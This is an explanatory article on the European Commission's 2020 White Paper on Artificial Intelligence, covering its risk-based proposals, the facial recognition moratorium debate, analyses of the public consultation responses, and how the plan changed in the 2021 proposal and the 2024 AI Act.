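# The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence: the proposal, the public consultation and the comparison with the AI Act

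## What the White Paper proposed

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. The White Paper, a policy document with no legal force, set out options for regulating artificial intelligence through binding law, and the Commission opened a public consultation on them. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a draft law, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

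White papers are a regular step in EU policymaking. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, they contain proposals for action in a specific area. They serve to start a debate among the public, interested groups, the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments. This debate can lead to political agreement. According to EU Monitor's *White paper*, they usually form the basis of one or more legislative proposals.

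### Origins

The White Paper followed two years of non-binding measures. The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 combined more investment with attention to AI's social and economic effects. In December 2018 the Commission presented a Coordinated Plan of some 70 joint actions, drawn up with the member states. It also appointed a High-Level Expert Group, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The Commission adopted the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; accountability; transparency; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination; and the wellbeing of society and the environment.

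The guidelines were voluntary, but they came with a checklist for companies, which more than 350 organisations tested in the second half of 2019. The Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight.

By then there was also a political deadline. As a candidate for Commission president in 2019, Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days. Her term began on 1 December 2019 (Drozdiak, 2020, *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*), so the deadline fell in early March. The Commission published the White Paper a few weeks before then, but it was a discussion document, and the bill took another fourteen months.

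The Commission also worried that member states would not wait for EU rules. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules for harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. Denmark had launched a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Malta had a voluntary certification system. The Commission feared that such schemes would split the single market, so that a company selling an AI system across the EU would have to satisfy different rules in each country.

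The White Paper has two halves. One, the "ecosystem of excellence", covers funding and skills. Investment in AI in 2016 was about €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia, and the Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. It listed six actions: a revised Coordinated Plan by the end of 2020; centres for research and testing; university networks with master's programmes in AI; a digital innovation hub specialising in AI in every member state, alongside a €100 million pilot scheme for equity finance; a public-private partnership on AI, data and robotics; and talks with healthcare providers, rural administrations and public service operators to speed up public sector adoption of AI. The other half, the "ecosystem of trust", contains the plan for regulation.

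### The gaps in existing law

The White Paper's case for regulation was partly economic. The European Commission reasoned that people who do not trust AI will not use it, so clear rules would speed up adoption. It called lack of trust "a main factor" holding AI back, but gave no figures. It was more specific about harm, citing research in which facial analysis programs seldom mistook the gender of lighter-skinned men but often mistook that of darker-skinned women. The Commission conceded that human decisions are biased too, but argued that the same bias in an AI system can affect far more people, without the social controls that keep human behaviour in check.

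In 2020, developers and users of AI already had to obey EU rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights, product safety and liability. The European Commission did not plan to replace these rules, but the White Paper identified several gaps in how they applied to AI. Safety law covered software inside a product, but outside a few sectors, such as medical devices, it was unclear whether it covered stand-alone software. General safety law applied to products but not to services, including health, financial and transport services that run on AI. The law also focused on risks present when a product goes on sale, although a system that learns or is frequently updated can become dangerous afterwards. Finally, the law held the producer responsible, which left matters unclear when someone else added AI to the product later.

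The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), issued alongside the White Paper, gives examples of several of these gaps. In one, Iceland had sent an alert about a children's smart watch that did the wearer no direct harm but was so poorly secured that a stranger could use it to track or contact the child. The Commission thought the existing concept of safety was broad enough to include such risks, but suggested writing them into the law explicitly. It also thought that an update that substantially changed the software might legally make the whole product a new one, which would then need a new safety check.

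Victims also faced difficulty proving their claims. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between the two. National laws based on fault require proof that somebody was at fault. With an AI system, the evidence may lie in code and data that only the defendant holds, and expert analysis may cost more than a victim can pay. The European Commission asked for views on two remedies without committing itself to either. For most applications, it was considering easing or reversing the burden of proof. For those that expose the public to serious danger, such as driverless vehicles and drones, it raised the possibility of strict liability, under which the victim gets compensation regardless of fault, perhaps with compulsory insurance as for cars.

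Enforcing fundamental rights raised a similar problem of evidence. EU law already prohibited discrimination in hiring, for example. But in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, a commentary for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, Gasparotti and Harta (2020) argued that if software interviews and rejects a job applicant and nobody can tell which factors decided the matter, the applicant may never be able to discover the discrimination, let alone challenge it. Much of what the Commission went on to propose, above all the duties to keep records, makes most sense as an answer to this problem. The Commission concluded cautiously that, besides adjustments to existing laws, new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

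### The two-part test

The Commission did not want to regulate every use of AI. It favoured a risk-based approach, which means that legal duties become stricter as the expected harm from a use of AI grows. In the White Paper the scale had only two steps. "High-risk" applications would have to meet new mandatory requirements, and all others would remain under existing law. A great deal therefore hung on the definition of high risk, and the European Commission proposed a test with two criteria:

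1. The application operates in a sector where, given the activities typical of that sector, "significant risks can be expected to occur".
2. The way people use the application in that sector is, in addition, such "that significant risks are likely to arise".

An application had to meet both criteria. The law would contain an exhaustive list of sectors, which the EU would review periodically. The Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples, and suggested that the public sector entry could include asylum, migration, border control, the courts, social security and employment services. It proposed no such list of uses. A use would instead be assessed by how severely it could affect people: whether it had legal or similarly significant effects on their rights, whether it could cause death, injury or significant material or non-material damage, and whether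 people could reasonably avoid its effects.

The European Commission illustrated the test with a hospital's appointment scheduling system. Healthcare would be a listed sector, so the system would meet the first criterion. But a flaw in it would not normally endanger anyone enough to justify legislation, so it would fail the second criterion and the new requirements would not apply. A system that performs medical tasks directly on a patient would very probably meet both criteria, because a fault could injure or kill. A use in an unlisted sector would fail the first criterion, so the new requirements would not apply to it, however dangerous it was, unless it fell under an exception.

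The choice of sectors could decide whether a system counted as high-risk, but the White Paper left the list of sectors unfinished. The Commission did not include finance in its examples of risky sectors, yet one of its examples of human oversight of high-risk systems involved software that rejects credit card applications. Either it expected to add finance to the list or it had not checked the two parts of the paper against each other. The 2021 proposal dropped the sector criterion.

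The White Paper proposed that some uses of AI would count as high-risk in any sector. One example was AI used in recruitment and in situations that affect workers' rights, because of its importance to individuals and because the EU already had laws on equality at work. Another was AI used for remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies". The Commission called these cases exceptional but mentioned applications that affect consumer rights as possible additions.

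Remote biometric identification has a narrower meaning than facial recognition. The European Commission used the term for identifying several people at a distance, in a public space and on a continuous basis, by checking their faces, irises or other bodily traits against a database. A camera network that scans a crowd for anyone in a police database fits this definition. The Commission distinguished this from authentication, in which a system compares two samples to confirm that a person is who he or she claims to be, as an automated passport gate does at an airport.

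### The requirements for high-risk systems

The mandatory requirements began with training data, the examples from which an AI system learns. The European Commission wanted data sets broad enough to cover the situations in which the system could become dangerous, and representative enough, for example in gender and ethnicity, to prevent unlawful discrimination. It also wanted privacy protected, but mostly relied on existing data protection law for this. Developers would have to keep records of how they had chosen the data and how they had programmed, trained and tested the system. In some justified cases they would also have to keep the data sets themselves. This material would be available to authorities for a limited period, with protection for trade secrets, so that they could trace a questionable decision to its source.

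The White Paper proposed that buyers and users be told what a system was for, under what conditions it would work as intended and how accurate they could expect it to be. People should also be told when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. To be robust, systems should produce reproducible outcomes, cope with errors and withstand attacks, including subtle attempts to tamper with their data. They should be accurate "or at least correctly reflect" their level of accuracy, so a mediocre system might pass if its documentation stated its accuracy correctly.

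Human oversight could take different forms depending on the use and its effects. The European Commission described four, and did not regard them as the only ones:

- A human reviews and approves the output before it takes effect, as when only an official may reject a claim for social security benefits.
- The output takes effect at once, but a human can review it afterwards. The rejected credit card application was the example here.
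- A human monitors the system while it runs and can intervene or switch it off, for instance with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers build limits into the system in advance, so that the driverless car stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

The degree of human control varies considerably across these four forms. An official who approves every decision has real power over each one, whereas a design limit may involve no human when it takes effect. The Commission did not settle which form should apply to which use.

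The White Paper has a separate heading on "specific requirements" for remote biometric identification, but the text beneath it restates existing law and adds no new requirements. EU data protection rules already prohibited, in principle, the processing of biometric data to identify a person, with exceptions on limited grounds, mainly substantial public interest. Police could process such data only where strictly necessary. Any use therefore had to be justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards. The European Commission left the question of what might justify its use in public places to a future debate.

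### Who would comply, and who would check

An AI system usually involves several parties, including the developer who builds it and the deployer who uses it. The European Commission proposed assigning each duty to the party best placed to address the risk. A developer can control the training data but may have little influence over how a customer uses the finished system, so the deployer should be responsible for the risks at that stage. The Commission left the question of who pays for damage to liability law. The rules would apply to any company that supplied AI products or services in the EU, wherever it was based.

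Before a high-risk system could go into use, it would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets its legal requirements. The EU has long required these assessments for many kinds of goods, and either the maker or an outside body carries them out, depending on the product. For high-risk AI, the European Commission envisaged testing, inspection or certification, possibly including checks of the algorithms and training data. It wanted to use existing product procedures where they existed. It leaned towards outside assessors and suggested that "notified bodies", which member states designate for such work, could carry out the assessments.

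The European Commission acknowledged that assessing AI systems in advance has limits. A system that keeps learning may need repeated assessments over its lifetime, and some requirements, such as the duty to inform users, are hard to verify beforehand. A system that failed its assessment because of its training data would have to be corrected, for instance by retraining it in the EU. Partly for these reasons, national authorities would also monitor systems already on the market, and people harmed by AI should be able to go to court.

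The European Commission suggested a voluntary label for applications that were not high-risk. A company could choose to meet the requirements that were mandatory for high-risk applications, or a similar set written for the purpose, and then display a quality mark. Once it used the mark, the requirements would bind it. Gasparotti and Harta, who had assessed an earlier version of the scheme, approved of it as the lightest burden on business. But they pointed out that companies rarely used the certificates already available under EU data protection law, because national authorities set different standards for granting them.

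The White Paper proposed a framework in which national authorities would cooperate on AI, exchange information, issue guidance and advise on standards. A committee of experts might assist the Commission. The White Paper did not propose a central European regulator for AI, and regulators for finance, medicines, aviation and data protection would keep their powers.

### The leaked draft and the facial recognition ban

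A December 2019 draft of the White Paper, which journalists obtained in mid-January 2020, went further than the final version on facial recognition. In *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, Stolton reported for the news site Euractiv that the rules could include a "time-limited ban" on facial recognition in public spaces. The ban would have applied to public and private users for a fixed period, "e.g. 3–5 years", while experts worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. The plan mattered in practice because Germany wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

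The draft set out five options and favoured a combination of three: mandatory requirements for high-risk applications, changes to safety and liability law, and a governance framework. The ban belonged to another option, on public authorities and facial recognition, and the draft warned, in a passage Drozdiak quoted, that such a measure "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". Gasparotti and Harta added that exceptions for research and security were under consideration. A wide security exception might have left much police use unaffected.

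The Commission quickly dropped the idea of a moratorium. A version of the White Paper dated 21 January no longer mentioned one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*, and the separate obligations for public administrations had gone as well. Opinion outside the Commission was divided, even among technology companies. Reuters' *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, likened a ban to using a cleaver where a scalpel would do, while Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, had voiced support. Unnamed insiders gave the fullest account of the reasons in a Financial Times story, reprinted by The Irish Times as *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*. One said that civil rights campaigners liked the idea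 but "the security community" opposed it. Another said that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed it. If that is right, the moratorium was more a draft idea than a settled policy.

In the published text, the European Commission instead promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places, and on common safeguards. The words "if any" kept a ban possible, but critics still attacked the Commission on the day of publication for ruling out a moratorium, as Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* recorded.

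Both the December and January drafts also listed the police as a high-risk sector. The final text does not include the police in its examples of risky parts of the public sector, although the Commission wrote elsewhere in it that AI in law enforcement may affect citizens' rights most directly. Wahl (2020), in *Commission: White Paper on AI*, still listed policing in a summary of the published paper.

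### What the paper left out

The White Paper excluded military AI in its opening pages and measures against the criminal misuse of AI in a footnote. It mentioned that the German Data Ethics Commission wanted to ban the most dangerous systems, but it proposed no bans itself. Even the riskiest application could go on the market if it met the proposed requirements and existing law.

The White Paper does not mention general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products, as they now do with large language models. Its two-part test is hard to apply to these models because it classifies an application by its sector and use, and a general-purpose model has neither until somebody builds a product with it. The closest thing to a rule for them is the principle that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk, but the Commission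 wrote that principle for a developer and a deployer of the same application.

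## What the consultation found

The public consultation opened on 19 February 2020 and closed on 14 June, after the European Commission extended the original deadline of 19 May. Anyone could fill in the online questionnaire, which covered three topics: support for AI in the economy and public administration, options for regulation, and safety and liability. Respondents could also set out their views in a free-form position paper, and some sent only that. The Commission published a summary of the results in July 2020 and a longer final report in November.

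### Who responded

The Commission received 1,215 completed questionnaires. The Commission official Scalzo (2021), in *A European strategy on AI*, gave this breakdown:

| Group | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Business and industry | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society | 160 | 13% |
| Academia | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Other | 72 | 6% |

The Commission has also put the total at over 1,250. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) shows that this larger figure includes position papers submitted without a questionnaire. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the analysis of policy options that accompanied the AI Act proposal, also cites "more than 1250 stakeholders". The percentages in the results come only from the questionnaire, so each is based on at most 1,215 responses, and many on fewer because respondents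 could skip questions.

The respondents were self-selected, and each response counted once, whether it came from one person or from an association of hundreds of companies. Citizens made up a third of the total, but their answers cannot be taken as representative of public opinion in the EU because they came only from people who had heard of the White Paper and were willing to complete a long questionnaire.

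NGOs organised some of the participation. In June 2020 the digital rights network EDRi published an answering guide, *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020), which proposed answers "based on upholding human rights first and foremost". Renda, Arroyo and colleagues analysed the written comments for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and found that NGOs had partly coordinated their answers to at least two questions. Interest groups of all kinds do this, and it does not weaken their arguments, but it affects how comments can be counted, because the number of similar comments partly reflects how well a group mobilised its allies.

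The mix of respondents can also vary greatly between consultations. In a later consultation on the AI Act's definition of an AI system and its prohibited practices, industry supplied 47.2% of the responses and citizens only 5.74%, according to *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS warned readers about the skew.

### The questionnaire answers

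In the questionnaire, respondents rated the importance of six possible problems with AI from 1 to 5: danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, actions nobody can explain, difficulty in getting compensation, and inaccuracy. Breaches of fundamental rights ranked highest, with 90% of respondents rating them important or very important, followed by discrimination at 87%.

These figures are high partly because of how the Commission asked about the concerns. Respondents did not have to rank them or weigh them against any benefit of AI, so they could call all six very important. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) quotes a complaint from the French aerospace company Thales that "the emphasis seems to be put more on concerns than on opportunities".

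Of the respondents, 42% wanted a new legal framework for AI, 33% thought existing law might have gaps and need amending, and 3% considered existing law fully sufficient. The rest had other opinions or none. Three quarters therefore saw a case for some legal change, but fewer than half asked for a new law of the kind the Commission later proposed.

Support for the individual requirements was much higher, with between 83% and 91% of respondents rating each of six mandatory requirements as important or very important. Five came from the White Paper's list for high-risk systems. The sixth was "clear liability and safety rules", which a company worried about legal uncertainty could support as readily as a consumer group. The question included no information about the cost of meeting the requirements.

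Respondents disagreed more about which systems the requirements should cover. Wahl reported that 42.5% agreed with limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk applications, while 30.6% doubted this. Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed. If all groups were equally likely to answer the question, about 38% of the other respondents agreed. If businesses had supplied 47.2% of responses, as they did in the later consultation, overall agreement would have been about 46%, only three or four percentage points higher.

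The Commission's final report also gives a figure of 59% support for the White Paper's definition of high risk, the two-part test of sector and use. Only 449 of the 1,215 respondents answered the question, so the 59% represents about 265 people, or 22% of all respondents. About 184 answered without supporting the definition, and 766 did not answer. The figure is therefore weak evidence of approval for the most important definition in the White Paper. The written comments suggest why so many respondents may have skipped the question. Renda and colleagues sorted the comments on limiting the rules to high-risk uses and found 33 respondents who called the definition unclear or wanted more detail, and 24 who thought a simple division into high and low risk was too crude.

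The questionnaire also asked people which use of AI worried them most. They most often named autonomous weapons (41 mentions), followed by biometric identification (34) and critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply (28). The White Paper had excluded military AI, so the most common answer was a use the Commission did not intend to regulate.

No position on remote biometric identification in public spaces won a majority. Of the respondents, 28% wanted a ban and 29.2% wanted EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used such systems there, so more than half opposed their use under the law as it stood in 2020. About a fifth would have allowed them in certain cases and under conditions. Only 6.2% thought that no further rules were necessary, and 17.1% had no opinion.

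On enforcement, 62% favoured combining checks before a system goes on the market with surveillance afterwards. In the written comments, Renda and colleagues counted 32 respondents who wanted independent outside assessments, including car makers as well as NGOs, and 29 who mainly wanted to avoid burdensome procedures. About half of respondents found the idea of a voluntary label for lower-risk systems useful, and a third did not. On liability, 60.7% supported revising the Product Liability Directive to cover particular risks of AI, and 47% wanted national liability rules adapted for all AI applications.

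The questions on funding and skills were less controversial. In their comments, 58 respondents stressed the need to build skills and 21 asked for easier data sharing. Some were sceptical of the Commission's plan for a "lighthouse" research centre, and 39 pointed to Europe's existing networks of AI research centres.

### Differences between business and other groups

Tallberg and colleagues used the questionnaire data to measure how far businesses differed from other organisations. They began with 1,216 responses, one more than the Commission's count. They removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. This left 505 responses: 201 from businesses, 109 from NGOs and consumer organisations, 85 from academic institutions and 110 from others, including trade unions and public authorities.

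Removing the 460 unidentified responses discarded a lot of data. The Commission had counted 406 citizens among the respondents, but only 132 were left to exclude after the unidentified responses were removed, so about 274 of the 460 were probably citizens. The other 186 or so would be organisations, nearly a quarter of all the organisations that took part, and nobody can tell whether their views differed from the rest.

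The study then gave each organisation two scores between 1 and 5. The concern score is the average of its ratings for the six possible problems with AI. The stringency score is the average of its ratings for the six mandatory requirements, with higher scores taken to mean a preference for stricter regulation. A statistical model produced these averages for each group:

| Group | Concern | Stringency |
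|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less concerned than every other group and attached less importance to the requirements. The difference held when Tallberg and colleagues examined each question separately, left out organisations based in Belgium, where many lobby groups have offices, and added respondents from outside the EU. But a score of 4 means "important", so the average business respondent still considered mandatory requirements important.

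The scores probably understate the disagreement, for two reasons. NGOs' scores were close to the maximum of 5, so the scale could not register a wish for anything stricter. The stringency score also measures how important a requirement is to a respondent, not how many systems it would cover or who would check compliance. A company could give human oversight a 5 and still want it for very few products. The written comments that Tallberg and colleagues quoted show sharper conflict on these matters. The technology industry association CCIA Europe warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", while PICUM, an NGO that works with undocumented migrants, insisted that a trusted outsider should verify compliance.

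Technology companies and their associations differed less from other businesses than one might expect. Their concern score was about 0.4 points lower, which was borderline statistically significant. Their stringency score was 4.06, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Differences between countries were more systematic. Tallberg and colleagues ranked countries by the strength of their commercial AI sector, using an index that includes the number of AI companies per head and funding for start-ups. A business's predicted concern score fell from about 4.1 where the sector was weakest to 3.8 where it was strongest, and its predicted stringency score fell from 4.4 to 4.1. The gap between business and other organisations widened as the sector grew stronger. The researchers suggested that this is because companies in strong AI countries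 have more to gain from an open European market, while NGOs there have already encountered the technology's problems. The data are consistent with this explanation but are not a direct test of it, because the questionnaire had no question about respondents' reasons.

Tallberg and colleagues were cautious about applying the results beyond the organisations that took part. Nobody has a list of every organisation with a stake in AI policy, so they could not check whether their sample was representative. Earlier studies of EU consultations reached different conclusions about whether business is over-represented. Some organisations may also have preferred other channels, such as private lobbying. The study's main comparison is between all companies and everyone else, which hides differences within each group.

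### The position papers

Respondents could choose their own subjects in the position papers, whereas the closed questions only measured support for the answers on offer. Renda and colleagues had analysts read 408 of the papers and fill in a standard form for each, with set questions, a short summary and up to three main arguments. The resulting numbers are minimums, because only three points from each paper could count as main arguments and an organisation might have had a view on a subject it did not mention.

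The most common argument, made in at least 74 papers (18%) from organisations of every type, was that the definition of high risk was unclear or needed improvement. Some papers called it too broad and others too narrow, and at least six supported the five risk levels of Germany's Data Ethics Commission instead. At least 19 called the two-part test inadequate. Several large companies and business associations opposed classifying systems by sector and wanted them assessed in context instead, so criticism of the sector list did not come only from those who wanted stricter rules.

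A total of 286 papers did not discuss the definition of AI. The White Paper did not explicitly define it, so the analysts used the definition from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which covers both machine learning and systems that follow rules written by people. At least 37 papers called this definition too broad and 27 called it too narrow. Business submitted 24 of the papers that called it too broad, often objecting that the law would cover ordinary software. Most academics and NGOs with a view on its scope wanted a wider definition, and some papers asked for it to include simpler automated decision systems.

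Most of the papers (344) did not explicitly discuss costs, which later became a subject of political argument. About three quarters of business respondents did not discuss them either. At least 46 papers mentioned the cost of compliance in general, and 29 mentioned administrative burdens. The US Chamber of Commerce, which was among those that objected strongly, predicted that compulsory conformity assessments would become a bottleneck and that small companies would avoid areas classed as high-risk or launch their products outside the EU.

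Some 94 papers discussed who should oversee the rules. At least 24 called for a new EU agency for AI, 15 supported a less formal committee or board, and 14 opposed any new institution. OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, suggested a cross-country structure with a permanent secretariat and a committee of experts. The secretariat would fund continuous measurement of AI systems and carry out spot checks. OpenAI's proposal went further than the cooperation between national authorities that the White Paper proposed.

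More than half of the papers did not discuss the requirements for high-risk systems. At least 23% expressed broad agreement with the Commission's approach, and 12% expressed broad disagreement. Businesses agreed more often than NGOs in their papers, 31% against 21%, which seems to contradict the questionnaire results. This is mostly because businesses were more likely to address the subject, which 62% of NGOs did not mention.

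Respondents who objected to the training data requirements argued that no developer can test every possible situation or produce a data set free of all bias. They also saw a conflict with data protection law, which often prevents companies from collecting the personal data needed to check for discrimination. Some suggested testing a system's results instead of its data. Others warned that retraining global products on European data alone would make them uneconomic, although the White Paper had suggested only that retraining might take place in the EU.

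The duty to keep records raised similar problems. Developers train a model many times with different settings and versions of the data, and respondents doubted that companies could document all of this by conventional means. Storing the data sets could also conflict with a person's right to have data deleted, or with licences that allow only temporary use of copyrighted material. Renda and colleagues did not report how many respondents raised these objections, but a real conflict between two laws is useful for the legislator to know about even if only one respondent identifies it.

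The position papers and the questionnaire gave very different results on some subjects. At least 21 papers were sceptical of the voluntary label and only eight clearly supported it, whereas about half of questionnaire respondents found it useful. This may be because people who mildly like an idea will tick a box for it but are unlikely to write a paper about it.

Only 19 of the 408 position papers, or 4.7%, asked for a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, compared with 28% of questionnaire respondents. But the questionnaire offered every respondent a ban as one of several possible answers, while 315 of the papers did not raise the subject, so the analysts could not count them for or against. Among the 93 papers that did raise it, about 20% wanted a ban. Another 19 wanted strict regulation and safeguards, and seven wanted a moratorium. NGOs wrote almost half of the papers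 that called for a ban, while only one of the 34 business papers that discussed the technology did so.

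## How the proposal changed on its way into law

The Commission presented its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft law, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), combined bans, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency rules. The European Parliament and the Council amended it over the next three years, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most features of the White Paper's plan changed along the way:

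| Feature | White Paper (2020) | 2021 proposal | AI Act as adopted (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | No explicit definition | Article 3(1), Annex I: software that uses listed techniques, including machine learning, logic-based and statistical methods | Article 3(1): a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs; no list of techniques |
| Test for high-risk | Sector and use must both carry significant risk, with exceptions such as recruitment | Article 6, Annexes II and III: safety components of certain regulated products, and listed uses | Article 6, Annexes I and III: the same two routes, with an exemption in Article 6(3) |
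| Bans | None | Article 5: four practices | Article 5: eight practices |
| Remote biometric identification | High-risk in every sector; public debate on its use in public places | Article 5: ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions; Annex III: otherwise high-risk | Article 5: the same ban, with narrower exceptions and more safeguards; Annex III: otherwise high-risk |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Training data, records, information, robustness and accuracy, human oversight | Articles 8–15: the same subjects, plus risk management | Articles 8–15: much the same; Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some deployers |
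| Who checks conformity | Preferably outside bodies | Article 43: the provider itself for most listed uses; outside bodies for many products and some biometric systems | Article 43: largely the same |
| Duties for other AI | No new ones | Article 52: disclosure of chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | Article 50: the same, plus machine-readable marking of synthetic content |
| Voluntary schemes | Quality label, binding on companies that use it | Article 69: codes of conduct | Article 95: codes of conduct |
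| General-purpose AI models | Not mentioned | No specific rules | Articles 51–56: duties for all such models, and more for the most capable |
| Governance | Cooperation between national authorities | Articles 56–59: national authorities and a European AI Board | Articles 64–70: also an AI Office in the Commission, an advisory forum and a scientific panel |

The requirements changed least. The European Commission took five of them from the White Paper. It considered others, including environmental wellbeing, privacy and effective redress, but left them out because it found them too vague, too hard to put into practice or already part of other laws. Both the proposal and the Act addressed a conflict that companies had pointed out in the consultation through Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct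 bias.

The definition of AI changed more than once. The 2021 proposal's list of techniques included statistical methods, which could have covered much ordinary software. The adopted Act dropped the list and requires that a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

### From sectors to uses

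The 2021 proposal replaced the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use with two separate routes into the high-risk category, and either is enough:

1. The system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU safety laws in an annex, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices, lifts and toys are examples of products with such laws.
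2. The system has one of the uses listed in Annex III. These fall into eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes.

The European Commission explained its change of mind in a footnote to the impact assessment. It argued that broad sectors do not help to identify risky uses, since document management in the justice sector may be low-risk, while an application in a supposedly low-risk sector may be high-risk. Only the second example counts against the White Paper, because its test could miss dangerous uses in unlisted sectors. The test's second criterion would already have kept the document management system out of the high-risk category, as it did the hospital's appointment software. Parliament did not share the Commission's view at the time. In October 2020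 it had proposed its own cumulative test of sectors and uses, with finance, banking and insurance among the sectors.

The Commission drew up its list from 132 uses of AI in a draft report by international standards bodies, adding cases from other sources, including the consultation. It judged them against ten criteria, such as how severe the harm could be, whether people could opt out and whether anyone could reverse the outcome. The Commission conceded that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so the list relies heavily on judgement.

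The AI Act still relies partly on sectors. Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the annex's eight areas. Covering a dangerous use outside them would require a new law, which is a milder version of the problem with the White Paper's sector list.

The Commission also considered a law that set out only general criteria and left each provider (the company that develops a system or has it developed) to decide whether its system was high-risk. This could have covered uses that the list missed, but the Commission rejected it because companies would face legal uncertainty and higher costs to find out whether the rules applied to them.

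Part of that idea returned during the negotiations. In 2021 the Council of the European Union (2021) rewrote the whole of Article 6 to make the classification clearer. Its position of December 2022 exempted listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's position of June 2023 counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. The result was Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, under which a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

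- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their work performance, finances or behaviour. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can overrule its decision. The document management system from the Commission's footnote would probably qualify for the exemption if it were listed in Annex III.

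### The options and the Scrutiny Board

The European Commission compared five options in the impact assessment:

- Option 1: a voluntary label for AI of any risk level, with binding requirements for companies that chose to use it.
- Option 2: separate rules for particular sectors and uses.
- Option 3: one law for all sectors, with mandatory requirements for high-risk systems.
- Option 3+: the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems.
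- Option 4: one law with the same mandatory requirements for all AI.

The Commission preferred Option 3+, which became the 2021 proposal. It dropped the White Paper's label for lower-risk systems, although Parliament and ministries in 14 member states supported one. The Commission thought a label could be too complex and costly for small companies, and that buyers might confuse it with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry. The necessary standards would also take a long time to write.

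On conformity assessment, the Commission moved further from the White Paper. In the consultation, 28% of respondents had supported outside assessment of high-risk applications and 21% had supported self-assessment. The Commission now argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, so providers of most systems in Annex III should check their own compliance, with authorities investigating afterwards. It also added a public database of these systems, partly so that outsiders could see what was in use.

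The adopted Act also took up two other ideas that the Commission had rejected. The Commission saw no need for a fundamental rights impact assessment because users of high-risk systems would normally have to assess the effects on data protection anyway. The Act requires public bodies and some private deployers to carry one out. More than 60 NGOs had asked for further bans, including on predictive policing, and the Commission had replied that the proposed requirements would make such systems safe enough to use. The Act bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

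An internal review had made the Commission explain more of these choices. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, discussed a first draft on 16 December 2020 and gave it a negative opinion. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Board found that the draft concentrated on the legal form of the options and included too little about their content. It asked for a firm justification of the four bans and the list of high-risk systems, an explanation of how a list that could change was compatible with legal certainty, and a more balanced account of the consultation, including minority views. The final version's long catalogue of discarded alternatives looks like a response to this criticism.

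The European Commission's Board approved the revised draft in March 2021 but was still dissatisfied with the figures on cost. The draft estimated that compliance would cost a business €6,000 to €7,000 per application at the outset, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Board found no clear justification or sources for these figures, and could not tell whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. The draft put no monetary value on any of the benefits, so it could not show that they exceeded the costs.

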